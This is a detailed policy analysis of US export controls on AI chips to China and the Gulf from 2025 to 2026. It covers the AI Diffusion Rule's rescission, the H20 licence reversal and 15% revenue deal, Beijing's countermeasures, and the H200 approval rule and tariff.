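These plans would have fitted poorly within the AI Diffusion Rule. The GB300 is faster than the B200, so Humain's first 18,000 chips would have used more than four-fifths of Saudi Arabia's national cap. At the B200's speed, G42's yearly share would have come to 3.6 billion TPP, so even as a validated operator it would have passed its 2027 allowance in the second year. Under the 7% limit, the American companies would have needed about 5.7 million such chips worldwide to place 400,000 in the UAE.

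Supporters of the agreements argued that the Gulf states would build data centres anyway and that the United States should supply them before China could. They also expected American operators to keep control of most of the chips in the UAE. Critics worried about diversion and Chinese customers renting the computing power. G42 had used Huawei equipment but had agreed to remove it before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

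After the US abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed US licences for AI chips, as they had since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. This was more than the rule's national cap, but roughly what the rule would have allowed a validated operator at that time. The first approvals were therefore much closer to the Biden administration's plan than the announcements in May had suggested.

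### A rule that remained law without enforcement

The rule remained in the regulations after the May announcement because BIS still had to issue a new regulation to repeal it. Commerce had published two versions of the announcement. In one, the department had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had "initiated" one, which was more accurate.

BIS's first attempt at a replacement was a final rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation", which it sent to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew by 13 March, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to an earlier official description of the project, BIS intended to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a simpler framework for deploying American AI technology abroad.

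In the meantime, a company that shipped 5,000 H100s to Poland without a licence was breaking a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge the risk themselves. Punishing a company for relying on an official announcement would have been difficult, but a later administration could have started enforcing the rule for new shipments.

The uncertainty also affected an older control on China. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved the 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to another section of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that companies then asked BIS whether the requirement still applied, since the government was not enforcing the rule that had moved it. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5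 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). By then the question had been open for more than a year, even though the administration had said in May 2025 that it wanted to keep American technology from adversaries.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, challenged the procedure by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast way to reject them. Commerce replied that it had only begun the repeal process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

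In its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO accepted the first part of this argument, that the planned repeal was not yet a final action. It rejected the second part, finding that the refusal to enforce was final because it applied to every company and Commerce had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments. Agencies can usually decide which violations to pursue first without going to Congress, but GAO said Commerce had set aside the legal duties themselves. It cited the department's own statement that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

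Under GAO's decision, Commerce should have sent the press release to Congress before acting on it. The decision had little practical force because GAO cannot compel an agency to enforce a rule, and Trump could have vetoed any resolution against the policy. Little protected the diffusion rule, since an instruction to staff was enough to stop it and the main legal objection came a year later.

BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule on remote access took effect. BIS removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions, and restored the earlier country-based licence requirements for chips. Morrison Foerster identified two important parts of the Diffusion Rule that survived.

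The Trump administration kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, the exception for advanced compute manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Before 2025, US authority over a foreign-made chip depended partly on where the chip was going. The AI Diffusion Rule extended that authority to chips bound for any country. Without this extension, BIS would have had difficulty applying its new restrictions to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil.

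## The H20 chip, from ban to paid licence, April to December 2025

On 9 April 2025, five weeks before it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration tightened its controls on China by telling Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth under the new licences.

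### The April letter

The government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export the H20, although the chip still complied with the October 2023 limits, which had not changed. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, which Nvidia had kept strong when it cut the chip's computing power.

The requirement applied to exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applied to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in any of those places. The government told Nvidia that it wanted to address the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer.

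US rules already restricted the use of American chips in large Chinese supercomputers, but that control depended on what buyers did with the chips after delivery. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a news report from April 2025, describes a policy group's allegation that the Chinese internet company Tencent had very likely broken the rules by training a large model at a site where it had installed H20s. The group made a similar allegation about the supercomputer that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. American officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in China to check such claims. A licence requirement for the chip itself let them stop a sale without proving how the buyer would use it.

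On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for the H20 would last indefinitely, and Nvidia made it public the next day. The news came as a surprise because, as Data Center Dynamics noted, press reports earlier that week had claimed that the administration would not restrict the chip after all. The reports said this was because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Officials began to grant licences less than four months after Nvidia's announcement.

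Using a letter allowed the government to act fast. Officials did not have to publish a technical threshold or set a future compliance date, so Nvidia had no chance to sell its stock first. The letter also made the control easy to relax. When the administration changed its mind in July, it had no regulation to repeal and could approve the applications while leaving the licence requirement in place.

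### What the restriction cost Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia warned investors in April that it expected to take a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it could no longer sell and parts it had already agreed to buy. It booked a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April (Nvidia, 2025).

Nvidia's lost sales exceeded the charge. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and the new requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter, or 15% of the revenue it would otherwise have forecast. Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate the damage, because the charge covers some of the stock that would have supplied those sales.

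AMD had a similar problem with the MI308, a weaker version of its MI300X designed for China. In April it expected charges of up to $800 million and said it would apply for licences, according to Evertiq's *AMD braces for potential $800 million hit from US export controls* (2025). AMD (2025) booked about that amount in the second quarter, and the charge turned what would have been an operating profit into an operating loss of $134 million. For both AMD and Nvidia, the charge equalled about a tenth of the quarter's revenue.

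AMD reported in February 2026 that it had reversed about $360 million of the charge in the last quarter of 2025, after obtaining licences. This left a net cost of about $440 million for the year.

Neither company was in danger. Between the quarters ending in October 2024 and October 2025, Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China fell from $8.1 billion to $3.0 billion, or from 23% of its total to 5%. Its total revenue still rose by 62% because demand elsewhere grew quickly. Nvidia told investors it was more worried that, in the longer term, Chinese developers would build their software for other companies' chips, making those companies stronger competitors in the rest of the world.

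### The July reversal and the trade talks

In mid-July Nvidia and AMD announced that the government would let them resume sales of the H20 and the MI308, which were unchanged since April. Relations with China had changed during that time.

The April restriction came during a trade war in which Beijing had answered Trump's tariffs by halting rare earth exports and requiring Chinese companies to get licences before selling to any foreign customer. China supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, weapons and electronics. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) described how China's export controls froze industries in the United States and Europe. By late May Washington had blocked sales of chip design software and aircraft parts to China, and it then relaxed those controls as part of the trade negotiations.

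Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to the same negotiations. He told CNBC in July that the renewed sales were part of an agreement with China on rare earth magnets, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, also saw the licences as part of the trade truce.

Officials gave other reasons too. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not want Chinese technology to become the world's standard, or Huawei to spread it abroad as Beijing had spread its infrastructure projects. Lutnick also played down the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and Trump later called it obsolete.

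These arguments are hard to reconcile. An obsolete H20 would have done little to make Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, and China would have had little reason to give up anything for it. But if the chip was valuable enough to trade for rare earths, the April concerns about supercomputers still mattered. The H20 was slow at training models but still useful for running them.

The argument about dependence was stronger than the one about obsolescence. Chinese companies had spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, and a steady supply would have given them less reason to switch to Huawei's. But in April the US government had stopped sales of the H20 even though the chip complied with every published limit, so a Chinese company that relied on it again in August would have been taking an obvious risk.

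Export controls are also hard to sustain once they become part of trade talks. A government that restricts a chip because of its military uses has reason to keep the restriction until those uses change or the chip becomes easy to obtain elsewhere. Once the government is willing to trade the restriction away, whether it stays in place depends on what the other side offers at the time.

### The 15% payment

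The government began its licence reviews in late July, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of Nvidia's August earnings call, and AMD's applications were still under review on 5 August. Huang met Trump on 6 August. The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences two days later, according to an earlier press report cited in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025).

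On 10 August, news outlets reported that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences, and that AMD would pay the same share on the MI308. Trump confirmed the arrangement the next day, saying he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down.

If the H20 earned Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 71%, paying 15% of revenue would have taken about 21% of the gross profit. That was still a good deal for Nvidia, because it had already written off much of its H20 stock and earned nothing from unsold chips.

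Wang described the payment as an add-on to the trade truce and a chance for the government to raise revenue. Bessent called the arrangement a model and a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it to other industries.

Members of both parties objected to the arrangement. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said the government should not set a precedent that gave it an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, called the arrangement a misuse of export controls and said he would ask about its legal basis. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, thought it suggested that political whim, not an assessment of Chinese military power, now determined what companies could sell. She called this "ruinous for a functioning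 export control regime".

Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, was more hopeful. He expected resistance from Congress, the press and officials to discourage further weakening of the controls. But in December 2025 Trump approved the much faster H200 for export.

### Was the payment legal?

The US Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. Southern states insisted on this in 1787 because they depended on exporting crops and feared that a northern majority would tax those exports. The ban has no exception for national security or for goods that need a licence.

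The government can still charge exporters a fee for a service, so the dispute depends on what separates a fee from a tax. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government could not collect on exports a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125% of the cargo's value. A fee has to match the service fairly closely, and the value of the cargo was a poor guide to how much a ship used a port.

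The 15% payment would have had the same weakness. Nvidia would have owed a hundred times as much on $1 billion of chips as on $10 million, although licensing them does not take officials a hundred times as much work. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the payment had no precedent, probably because export taxes are unconstitutional. He considered 15% of sales revenue a standard tax, whatever the government called it, and did not expect the arrangement to last.

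A second problem is that the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of an export licence application. The companies had agreed to pay in order to get the licences, so it is possible but weak to argue that the ban covers only application fees and not a share of later sales.

A better defence is that the companies consented. Trump presented the arrangement as a negotiated deal, and BIS often attaches conditions to licences, such as limits on who may use a product. On this view, the 15% payment was another condition, and a company that disliked it could have declined the licence. But a payment doesn't reduce the risk from an export, as the usual conditions do. If consent were enough, the government could get around the ban on export taxes by requiring a licence for any product and selling the approval.

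No court decided the question in 2025. The companies that would have owed the money had the clearest grounds to sue, but they also had the most to lose from a quarrel with the officials who issued their licences. Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

The government did not issue a regulation requiring the payment that year either. In late August Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had published nothing that required it. She told Bloomberg that Nvidia already had licences and would not have to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. By November Nvidia was describing the expectation as "15% or more".

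AMD was more willing to pay. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said on 4 December that the company had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the 15% if it shipped them (Cherney, Nellis and Pan, 2025, *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax*). AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China that quarter, so it would have owed about $58.5 million, but it is unclear whether it paid. The government instead charged for the H200 through a 25% import tariff, applied when the chips entered the United States for inspection.

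### How Beijing responded

While American officials were deciding how much to charge for the H20, Chinese officials were giving companies reasons not to buy it. At the end of July, regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had "back doors", hidden features that would let an outsider get into a system or shut it down.

The suspicion came partly from an American attempt to stop smuggling. Members of Congress had proposed requiring security features in AI chips, and Michael Kratsios, a Trump adviser on AI policy, had suggested building in location tracking. A tracker could show the US government that a chip bound for Malaysia had ended up in China, but a Chinese buyer could see it as a means of surveillance. Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them.

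On 10 August, the day news of the 15% payment came out, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it. Chinese officials also warned companies against using Nvidia's chips, particularly for government-related work.

Wang doubted that this would stop private companies. He expected internet groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, and start-ups such as Moonshot, to buy most of Nvidia's chips because they needed them to develop AI. Huawei's best chips compared well with the ones Nvidia sold in China, but companies that already used Nvidia's software would have had to adapt their programs to switch.

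The official pressure was stronger than he expected. By November Nvidia was telling investors that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and restricted them from "purchasing, importing, or using" Nvidia's data-centre products. These restrictions went well beyond advice about sensitive government work. Beijing also issued guidance that new data-centre projects with state funding should use only Chinese AI chips.

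On 15 September Chinese competition regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which China approved its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The conditions included fair treatment of Chinese customers, and the regulators said Nvidia had offered those customers weaker products. Nvidia had made the products weaker to comply with US export controls, which exposed it to penalties in China.

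A Chinese agency also endorsed standards for AI chips in new and renovated data centres. The standards concern a chip's computing performance per watt and relative to its memory bandwidth. Nvidia warned that Beijing could apply them in a way that made it impossible to design a suitable chip.

The second of these measures is a problem for the H20. Each second, the chip performs 148 trillion operations and reads 4.0 trillion bytes from memory, a ratio of 37 operations per byte, compared with about 206 for the H200. If China required a high ratio, Nvidia would have to add computing power, which would take the H20 over the US limit on TPP, or reduce memory bandwidth, which would remove the chip's main advantage over Chinese chips.

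### Few sales for Nvidia, more for AMD

Fortune reported that Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences by late August, although the company thought sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if tensions eased. Sales that quarter came to about $50 million, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4* described them as having stalled. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in its February 2026 annual report, gave a total of about $60 million, less than 1% of the $8 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia had expected to lose in a single quarter.

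| | Nvidia H20 | AMD MI308 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge expected in April 2025 | Up to $5.5 billion | Up to $800 million |
| Charge booked | $4.5 billion | About $800 million |
| Sales to China reported after licensing began | About $60 million | About $390 million |
| 15% of those sales | About $9 million | About $58.5 million |

Beijing's pressure was probably the main reason for Nvidia's low sales. US licensing may also have limited them, because it covered only certain H20s for certain customers. Chinese companies may also have preferred to wait for a better chip, since Trump had said in August that he might let Nvidia sell a reduced version of a Blackwell chip.

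AMD's results show that Chinese companies would still buy licensed American chips. Much of its $390 million in sales probably came in the last weeks of December, because Su spoke early that month as if shipments had not yet begun. On 17 December she met China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, in Beijing. MLex (2025) reported that Li promised foreign companies, including AMD, greater opportunities in China.

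This was a much warmer reception than Nvidia had received, possibly because Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, so restricting its sales did more to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers than restricting AMD's would have. Buying from AMD too would also have made Chinese companies less dependent on a single American supplier. The difference makes it hard to blame the H20's failure on a general Chinese refusal to buy American AI chips.

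### A control that depended on two governments

After August 2025, Nvidia could sell H20s in China only if the US government permitted the sale and the Chinese government did not block it. In November, Nvidia told investors that it could not offer a competitive data-centre chip that both governments would approve, and that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market.

| Period | US policy | Chinese policy and demand | H20 sales to China |
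|---|---|---|---|
| Late January to 9 April 2025 | No licence needed | Companies buying in large quantities | $4.6 billion |
| 9 April to early August 2025 | Licence needed, sales halted | Companies still wanted the chip | None under licence |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Licences for some customers | Officials discouraging and then restricting purchases | About $60 million |

The US control had lost much of its force by August, but H20 sales stayed very low in the last period because a Chinese restriction had largely taken its place. The sales figures alone therefore don't show that US policy had loosened.

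Washington restricted H20 sales to limit China's computing power, while Beijing restricted them so that Chinese companies would stop depending on American suppliers. Both policies reduced sales in the autumn of 2025, but Beijing could let companies import more Nvidia chips if Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand, then restrict imports again once domestic production had caught up.

A Chinese restriction is therefore a poor substitute for an American one from Washington's point of view, because Beijing has less reason to refuse a chip the further it is ahead of Chinese chips. The H20 was close enough to Huawei's products that Beijing could discourage purchases and tolerate the loss. A faster American chip would be harder to refuse, and it is the kind the US controls were meant to keep out of China.

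The American reversals probably made the decision easier for Beijing. In four months the H20 had gone from legal to restricted, and then to available only with a US licence, which Washington could stop granting again. Nvidia warned that licences could be temporary and that repeated changes encouraged customers to look elsewhere. Chinese officials who wanted companies to switch to domestic chips could point to the April letter as evidence that American supplies were unreliable.

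## Approval of the more powerful H200 for China, October 2025 to January 2026

Nvidia was selling almost no H20s in China by October 2025, and the debate in Washington had moved on to faster chips. President Trump decided not to offer China Nvidia's latest generation, Blackwell, but on 8 December he approved the H200, the best chip of the previous generation. In January 2026 BIS turned the approval into a rule with conditions on quantity, testing and use, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff to collect the government's share.

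### The Busan summit and the Blackwell chip

On 29 October 2025, Trump called Nvidia's Blackwell chip "super-duper" and said he might discuss it with President Xi Jinping, whom he met the next day in Busan, South Korea. Nvidia was working on a version for China, the B30A, with about half the performance of its top Blackwell chip.

After the meeting, Trump told reporters that China would talk to Nvidia and others about buying chips, but added, "We're not talking about the Blackwell" (Free Malaysia Today, *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi*, 2025). He compared the United States to a referee between Nvidia and China. This understated his role, since Nvidia needed a US licence to sell any of these chips in China.

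Trump had wanted to raise the subject. Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025), in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked Trump to allow Blackwell sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's data centres. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also opposed them, although both had helped to lead the trade talks. The US government was already preparing other concessions in return for rare earth magnets.

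Lutnick had defended the H20 licences in July as part of a similar exchange, so he evidently accepted trading some chips but thought others were too valuable. The restriction on Blackwell survived the summit because Trump's advisers agreed that it should stay. If Trump had overruled them, BIS could have begun licensing Blackwell chips without a new law.

Huang said that week that Nvidia had not applied for licences for its newest chips because Beijing did not want the company in China. Both accounts can be true if he lobbied Trump without applying. Beijing's attitude may also have depended on the chip. One person familiar with the Chinese market told reporters that buyers would still consider the B30A if Washington approved it.

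By late November, officials were discussing the H200 instead. Lutnick said on 24 November that Trump was listening to "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025).

### The announcement of 8 December 2025

Trump (2025) announced in a social media post that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, under conditions that protected national security. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively". AMD, Intel and other American companies would get the same treatment. The deal excluded Blackwell chips and Rubin, the generation due after Blackwell.

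The post gave the government's share as "$25%". A White House official confirmed that this meant 25%, up from the 15% that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to in August, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell or on what conditions. BIS published the conditions five weeks later.

Trump also blamed the Biden administration for making companies spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. But Chinese companies had bought the A800, H800 and H20 in large quantities, and Nvidia took its $4.5 billion charge on the H20 because Trump restricted the chip's export in April 2025.

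That same day, federal prosecutors in Texas made public a smuggling case involving the H200. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the scheme.

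Prosecutors charged two other men. They alleged that workers for one of them replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

Prosecutors said in their statement that exporting these chips to China was "strictly prohibited". In affidavits, BIS investigators ranked them among the most sensitive and tightly controlled technologies, CyberScoop reported. The prosecutions were still legally consistent with Trump's announcement, because exporting an H200 without a licence remained a crime. Officials would also know who had the chips if sales were licensed, which they would not with smuggling. But Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge of the case, had called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority", which is an argument against selling them to China at all.

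### How the H200 compares with the H20

The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, about 1.5 times the memory and 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. The approval therefore made a much bigger difference to training AI models than to running them.

In training, a chip uses each piece of data it fetches in many calculations, so its processing speed usually determines how fast training goes. If processing speed were the only limit, 10,000 H200s could do as much training as 67,000 H20s. A company using H20s would also need far more electricity, buildings and networking equipment for the same result.

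When a model writes an answer, the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much data about 57 times a second and the H200 about 69 times, so for a single user the model would write only 20% faster on the H200.

The H200's extra memory helps when many people use the model at once. After loading the same model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left to store data from ongoing conversations, while the H200 has 71. The H200 can therefore handle more conversations together, reading the weights once for all of them. In a similar comparison, NVIDIA found that the H200 ran Llama 2, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, which has the same processing speed but less memory.

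A Chinese company with a licence for the H200 would escape most of the October 2023 rule's limit on training.

The H200 also outperforms the best Chinese chip. The table's figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

| | Nvidia H20 | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 2,370 | 12,032 | about 15,840 |
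| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 3.2 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second |

The 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP, but the gap seems to be wider in practice. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C delivered 60% of the performance of an H100. Huawei did not plan to release a chip that beat the H200 until the end of 2027. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, China's *Securities Times* reported that the H100 and H200 were still the better choice for heavy training work.

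Supporters of the sale pointed out that Blackwell chips are faster than the H200, but a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) so compared the chips by cost. It estimated that an H200 cluster for training would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster, while for many uses of finished models the cost would be about the same.

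The estimate for training assumes that developers use 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. If developers learned to train large models that way, the H200 would offer only about a fifth as much computing power per dollar as Blackwell chips. In December 2025, no leading company was known to be doing this on a large scale, and 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips like the H100 and H200.

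### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, if the exporter certified that it met a list of conditions. Meeting the conditions did not guarantee a licence, and exporters that omitted the certifications still faced a presumption of denial.

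A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore could not design a less powerful Blackwell chip to fit just below the new ceilings, the way it had designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 rule.

#### The cap on quantity

For each type of chip, exports to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measured shipments by their combined total processing performance (TPP) since the chip first went on sale, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips.

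*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Nvidia may have sold around two million H200s in the United States. The cap would then have been about one million.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued in December that the number of chips mattered more than the approval itself, because a few hundred thousand H200s would have a very different effect from several million. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies would probably buy more than two million in a year without restrictions. A cap of one million would still have allowed a large number of chips, but less than half of that estimate.

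The cap would rise only as Americans bought more H200s, and many of them were already moving to Blackwell. Read literally, it also excluded any chip made only for China, because it limited exports to half of a chip's American sales. The H20 would not have qualified, although it is much less powerful than the H200.

#### The supply certification

An exporter had to show that its sales to China would not delay any American customer's order for the same chip or any of the exporter's other advanced chips. It also had to certify that manufacturers would not divert capacity from chips of similar or greater sophistication meant for the United States.

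If TSMC was working at full capacity, Nvidia would have found it hard to prove that making H200s for China did not divert capacity from American customers. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with the same 4-nanometre process, and both generations need high-bandwidth memory. Selling an H200 from existing stock takes nothing from American customers, but making a new one may use capacity that could have gone into a Blackwell chip. BIS did not explain how it would decide whether a company had diverted capacity, so officials had a lot of discretion to approve or refuse an application.

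#### Testing in an American laboratory

Every shipment had to pass through an independent laboratory in the United States before export. The laboratory had to be headquartered there, could not be under Chinese control, and could have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. It would choose a sample of chips from each batch and confirm that their processing speed, memory and connections were no better than the exporter had stated. BIS could disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason.

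In December a White House official had described this step as a security review by US officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) also refers to verifying a chip's "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to check only technical specifications. Nvidia already publishes most of these, so the test would mainly catch mislabelled or modified chips. The testing requirement also brought chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government could charge an import tariff.

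#### Customers and remote access

The exporter had to confirm that the chips were not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. Because a Chinese data-centre operator could rent the chips to others, the exporter also had to:

- describe how the buyer would screen its customers and protect the chips physically
- list any customers in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries that would rent the computing power, including foreign branches of companies from those countries
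- verify that military users and companies on US blacklists would not get remote access to the chips.

Operators that rented out computing power also needed BIS's permission to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the exporter had not named in the application. Chinese technology companies often publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but a cloud company such as Alibaba apparently could not have done that with a model trained on licensed H200s.

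These checks depend heavily on the buyer's honesty. Nvidia would have to get its information from the data-centre operator, and American officials would struggle to verify it. The cap and the laboratory test are easier to enforce because they rely on sales records and shipments within the United States.

### What stayed under a presumption of denial

The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Other sales of the same chip to Chinese companies still faced a presumption of denial.

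| Transaction | Review policy |
|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to a data centre in Shanghai, with the certifications | Case by case |
| H200s sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
| H200s resold by one company in China to another | Presumption of denial |
| H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Blackwell chips for any Chinese company | Presumption of denial |

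Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo also gained nothing from the change.

The treatment of Malaysia looks odd, because American officials could probably inspect a data centre there more easily than one in Shanghai. Commercial competition may explain it. McGuire noted that Chinese cloud companies had no large AI data centres abroad because they lacked chips, which left the world market to American companies. With H200s in Malaysia or Brazil, Alibaba could have competed with Microsoft for customers. The restriction only partly prevented this, since a Chinese company that received H200s at home could send its Chinese-made chips abroad.

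### How the 25% became an import tariff

Trump imposed the 25% charge on 14 January 2026 in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

An H200 bound for China would go through these steps:

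1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The exporter brings it into the United States for testing and pays 25% of its import value. On a chip worth $20,000, that is $5,000.
3. An independent laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. The exporter sends the chip to China under a BIS licence.

Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, through a refund called drawback, but Trump ruled this out for the new tariff. He also exempted chips for large American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public services, and many consumer and industrial uses. The tariff therefore fell on chips "not intended for use in the United States", in the words of the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

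The tariff applied only to chips within two narrow ranges of performance:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Range that fits the H200 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Range that fits the MI325X | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

Some chips that BIS could license under the new policy were outside both ranges. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second is too low. The H200 NVL, a lower-power version of the H200, also seems to have been outside both ranges. Its advertised speed is equivalent to about 836 trillion operations per second without sparsity, or a TPP of about 13,400. Nvidia could apparently have applied to sell either chip to China without owing the 25%.

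#### Was the tariff legal?

The tariff avoided the main legal problem with the 15% arrangement, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports, and Congress has given the president power over some import duties. Customs officers would collect the tariff when a chip arrived, so it was not a charge for an export licence application either. Nvidia now had the published legal document it had been waiting for since August.

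A critic could reply that the government was still taxing exports indirectly. The new licensing policy required exporters to bring chips into the United States, most chips that stayed there were exempt from the tariff, and exporters could not reclaim the duty on chips that left. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that chips eligible for the new policy would presumably be subject to the tariff on their way to the laboratory. In the 1998 harbour maintenance case, the Supreme Court considered how a charge worked as well as what the government called it.

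The government could answer that the tariff would also apply to some chips for American users. The exemption for data centres covered only those that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so a company with a smaller site might have had to pay unless another exemption applied. This makes the tariff easier to defend than a share of sales to China, but it probably applied to few chips for American users.

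The national security argument for the tariff was weaker. Trump justified it by saying that the United States depended too much on foreign chips, but an H200 that spends a few days in an American laboratory and then goes to Shanghai does not increase that dependence. Even so, courts have usually given presidents wide discretion under section 232.

The tariff also gave the government a continuing financial interest in the sales. If Nvidia had imported a million H200s for China at $20,000 each, the government would have collected $5 billion. Stopping the exports would have meant giving up that income.

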